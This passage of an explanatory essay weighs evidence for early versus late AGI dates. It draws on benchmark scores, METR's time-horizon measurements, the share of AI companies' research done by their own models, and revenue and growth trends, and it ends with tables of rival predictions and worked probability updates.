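The programming question from the same wave shows how quickly a benchmark can lose its value. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The jump was real but smaller than the percentages suggest. A reader of the institute's article noted that GPT-5.2 had solved five of the 15 problems, while four earlier models had solved three between them.

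Other tests have almost no room left for improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Forecasters who expect AGI early and those who expect it late should now both predict scores near 100% on tests like these. If one side gives such a score a 99% chance and the other gives it 97%, a reader who thought both sides equally likely to be right should raise the first side's chance from 50% to only 50.5% after seeing the score.

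A high score on a new benchmark with checkable answers would do little to tell the two sides apart, because both have seen how quickly AI masters such benchmarks. They disagree about how soon AI with that skill will work reliably without supervision, and about whether AI research will speed itself up.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR's *time horizon* bears more directly on that disagreement than a test score does. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve showing how an AI model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model an 80% chance of success. It measures how hard the tasks are, and AI usually finishes them several times faster than people do.

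In May 2026 the best 80% time horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, was published on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update found that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

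Faisal doesn't give a success rate for the week-long tasks, but it is probably 50%, the rate METR uses most often. If the 80% time horizon has doubled every 3.6 months since May, it would now be about 11 hours. AI may therefore already have passed the eight-hour milestone that LEAP's superforecasters expected in 2028 and its experts in 2030.

Some specialists were also too cautious. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, Cotra already considered this forecast much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). A new model had reached about 12 hours, although the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

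The interval is too wide to read much into any single value. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that fitting other reasonable curves could double a recent model's 80% time horizon or cut its 50% time horizon by up to 35%. The growth rate is more dependable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need to complete the tasks. It finds that the doubling time never changes by more than 10%, while errors in the human times could move the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

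Equal multiples of task length can also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Recent doublings deserve more weight in forecasts because they came after that easy stretch.

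The next test is whether growth slows. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after an earlier 2026 update, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027 because companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. They can't keep doing so once it takes up a large share of their computing power. November's figure shows no slowdown yet.

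An 80% time horizon that starts at 3.1 hours in May 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months would reach about 140 hours by the end of 2027 and 1,400 by the end of 2028. At the older pace of doubling every seven months, it would reach about 22 and 72 hours. A horizon above 167 hours, roughly a working month, by the end of 2028 would show that growth had been faster than the older pace on average. It would not show that the fast growth had lasted, because about nine months of fast growth followed by the older pace would also pass 167 hours by then.

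Even a time horizon of 1,400 hours would not show that AGI had arrived. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR compares an AI model's performance to that of a new hire who doesn't know the project, and says AI does worse on messier tasks. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 can therefore accept a very long time horizon without contradiction.

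### Work without a marking scheme

METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI found a similar weakness in ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

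People who expect AGI late would predict these failures, but the failures only show what models could do in late 2026. Reinforcement learning is easiest where a computer can check the answer, which helps explain why AI improved first at mathematics and programming. If models still can't design a useful test in 2029, after three more years of large investments, that will be much stronger evidence that skills learned on checkable tasks don't carry over to other work. If they can by 2028, the sceptics will lose one of their best arguments.

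Another measure is the share of AI companies' own research tasks that agents can complete without help. In November 2026 OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. The odds of success nearly tripled in those seven months, from 0.30 to 0.85. If the odds keep growing at that rate for another 14 months, agents will complete about 87% of such tasks by December 2027, three months before OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher.

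The success rate could also level off at 60% or 70% if the remaining tasks need judgement. The rate covers only the tasks that researchers hand over, so it can fall while the agents improve if researchers start giving them harder work.

A better test would be whether people still need to direct the research. In September 2026 OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. If an AI system chose and completed a three-month research project, with people setting only the general goal, that would be hard to reconcile with a median AGI forecast of around 2050. An outside evaluator would have to confirm the result, since AI companies have an interest in it.

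### Whether AI research speeds itself up

METR's staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 to estimate how much AI was accelerating the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

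The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure for all developers was 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier results, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But METR had little reason to exaggerate, and its result was higher than some well-informed people had expected. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this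 year.

A constant speed-up has very different consequences from a growing one. The overall median forecast of LEAP's experts is about 2057, 31 years after they were asked. If they were assuming progress at the old rate, and progress instead ran at a constant twice that rate, those 31 years of progress would take 15.5 years and the median would move to about 2042.

If the rate of progress keeps doubling every two years, two years at double speed, two at four times and two at eight times would produce 4 + 8 + 16 = 28 years of progress. The remaining three years' worth would take about two months, and AGI would arrive in about 2032. This assumes that the index measures what AGI requires and that the experts had not already allowed for a speed-up. Even so, measuring four times the old rate by the end of 2028 should move forecast dates much more than another report of twice the old rate.

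Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings by its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated from the company's data that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Whether this happens is one of the earliest checks on the short-timeline view.

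METR's findings so far fall short of that. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found a substantial improvement on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

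### Jobs, growth and revenue

A company could report impressive research figures while most jobs stayed the same, so forecasters also need evidence from the wider economy. LEAP's fourth wave included a useful question about when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion or more. Experts gave a median of 2032 and superforecasters 2033, and both groups gave a 5% chance by the end of 2027. Such small teams could hardly run companies of that value unless AI did most of the work, although a stock-market bubble could inflate the valuations.

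Hiring is harder to interpret, because the share of junior hires could stay low either because AI does the junior work or because the economy is weak. People with no more than a year's experience made up 7% of new hires at the largest technology companies, down from 15% in 2023, and the median expert expected the share to stay close to 7% through 2040. The growth of driverless taxis could show whether LEAP's experts or its superforecasters were more accurate, but it would be weak evidence about non-physical jobs.

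Economic growth is a slow and noisy indicator. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected rapid AI progress to raise annual US growth by only about a percentage point before 2030. A recession or a construction boom could easily hide a change that small. The economists would be surprised if AI added more to yearly productivity growth by 2030 than the 0.65 points that computers added in the late 1990s.

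Revenue is easier to measure. OpenAI and Anthropic were earning a combined $100 billion a year by July 2026. That will reach about $475 billion by the end of 2027 if it triples every year, or about $180 billion if it grows by 50% a year. Useful tools can earn that much without being AGI, so high revenue is only moderate evidence for early dates. A sudden stop in growth would be stronger evidence against them.

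### Rival predictions for 2027 to 2030

The following predictions extend the trends described above. Neither LEAP's panelists nor the company leaders have endorsed them as a set.

| Indicator | Latest figure | If AGI is coming by about 2030 | If AGI is coming around 2050 | Separates the two? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tests with checkable answers | 98% to 100% on several | Near 100% | Near 100% | No |
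| Largest data centres | 36 gigawatts in 2024 | About 90 or more by 2030 | About 90 by 2030 | Hardly |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026, perhaps 11 hours now | 140 hours by end of 2027, 1,400 by end of 2028 | 22 hours by end of 2027, 72 by end of 2028 | Partly |
| OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks completed without help | 46% in October 2026 | 87% by December 2027 | Levels off at 60% to 70% | Partly |
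| Share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads | 26% in August 2026 | More than half by mid-2027 | Below half until people no longer need to supply the judgement | Yes |
| Anthropic's pace of progress, compared with 2024–25 | About 2 times | At least 4 times by end of 2028 | Stays between 1.5 and 2.5 times | Yes |
| $10 billion companies with five or fewer employees | Fewer than three in late 2025 | Three by 2028 or 2029 | Three by 2032 or later | Yes |
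| US economic growth | Varies too much from quarter to quarter | Above 3.3% a year in 2028–2030 | 2% to 2.6% a year | Weakly |
| AI's addition to yearly productivity growth | No agreed figure | Above 0.65 points by 2030 | About 0.3 points by 2030 | Weakly |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annual revenue | $100 billion in July 2026 | $475 billion by end of 2027 | $180 billion by end of 2027 | Partly |

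### How far each result should move a forecaster

To update on a result, a reader has to estimate how likely each side would have thought it was. The next table uses rough probabilities for an early forecaster, who thinks AGI by 2030 is 80% likely, and a late forecaster, whose median is around 2050. The last two columns show how much a reader who began by trusting both equally should trust the early forecaster afterwards.

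| Result | Early forecaster's probability | Late forecaster's probability | Trust in early forecaster after yes | Trust in early forecaster after no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon above 167 hours by end of 2028 | 85% | 40% | 68% | 20% |
| AI completes three-month research projects without direction by end of 2028 | 70% | 10% | 88% | 25% |
| Progress at least four times the 2024–25 rate by end of 2028 | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |
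| Three tiny companies worth $10 billion each by end of 2028 | 40% | 12% | 77% | 41% |
| Combined revenue above $400 billion by end of 2027 | 60% | 25% | 71% | 35% |
| US growth above 3.5% a year in 2028–2030 | 35% | 8% | 81% | 41% |
| AGI by end of 2030, under a definition both accept | 80% | 3% | 96% | 17% |

Readers who disagree with these probabilities can substitute their own and repeat the calculation. But it would be a mistake to multiply the results together, because the time horizon, the research projects and the pace of progress all depend on the same models.

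A long time horizon would be the weakest evidence for early dates, because the late forecaster half expects it. Not seeing one would be the strongest evidence against early dates available before 2030. The tiny companies would be strong evidence for early dates if they appeared, but their absence in 2028 would be only weak evidence against, because even the early forecaster doesn't expect them by then.

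A LEAP panelist who gives a 10% chance that the company leaders are right about 2030, and otherwise shares the experts' dates, would have an overall median of about 2053. If AI completes three-month research projects without direction by the end of 2028, she should raise that 10% to about 44%, which would move her median to about 2035. If it doesn't, the 10% should fall to about 4%, and her median would move much less, to 2056.

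By contrast, a company leader who is 80% confident in the early forecast would become 97% confident after a success and 57% confident after a failure. If 2030 then ends without AGI, the leader's dates will have been wrong, and high benchmark scores should not excuse them.
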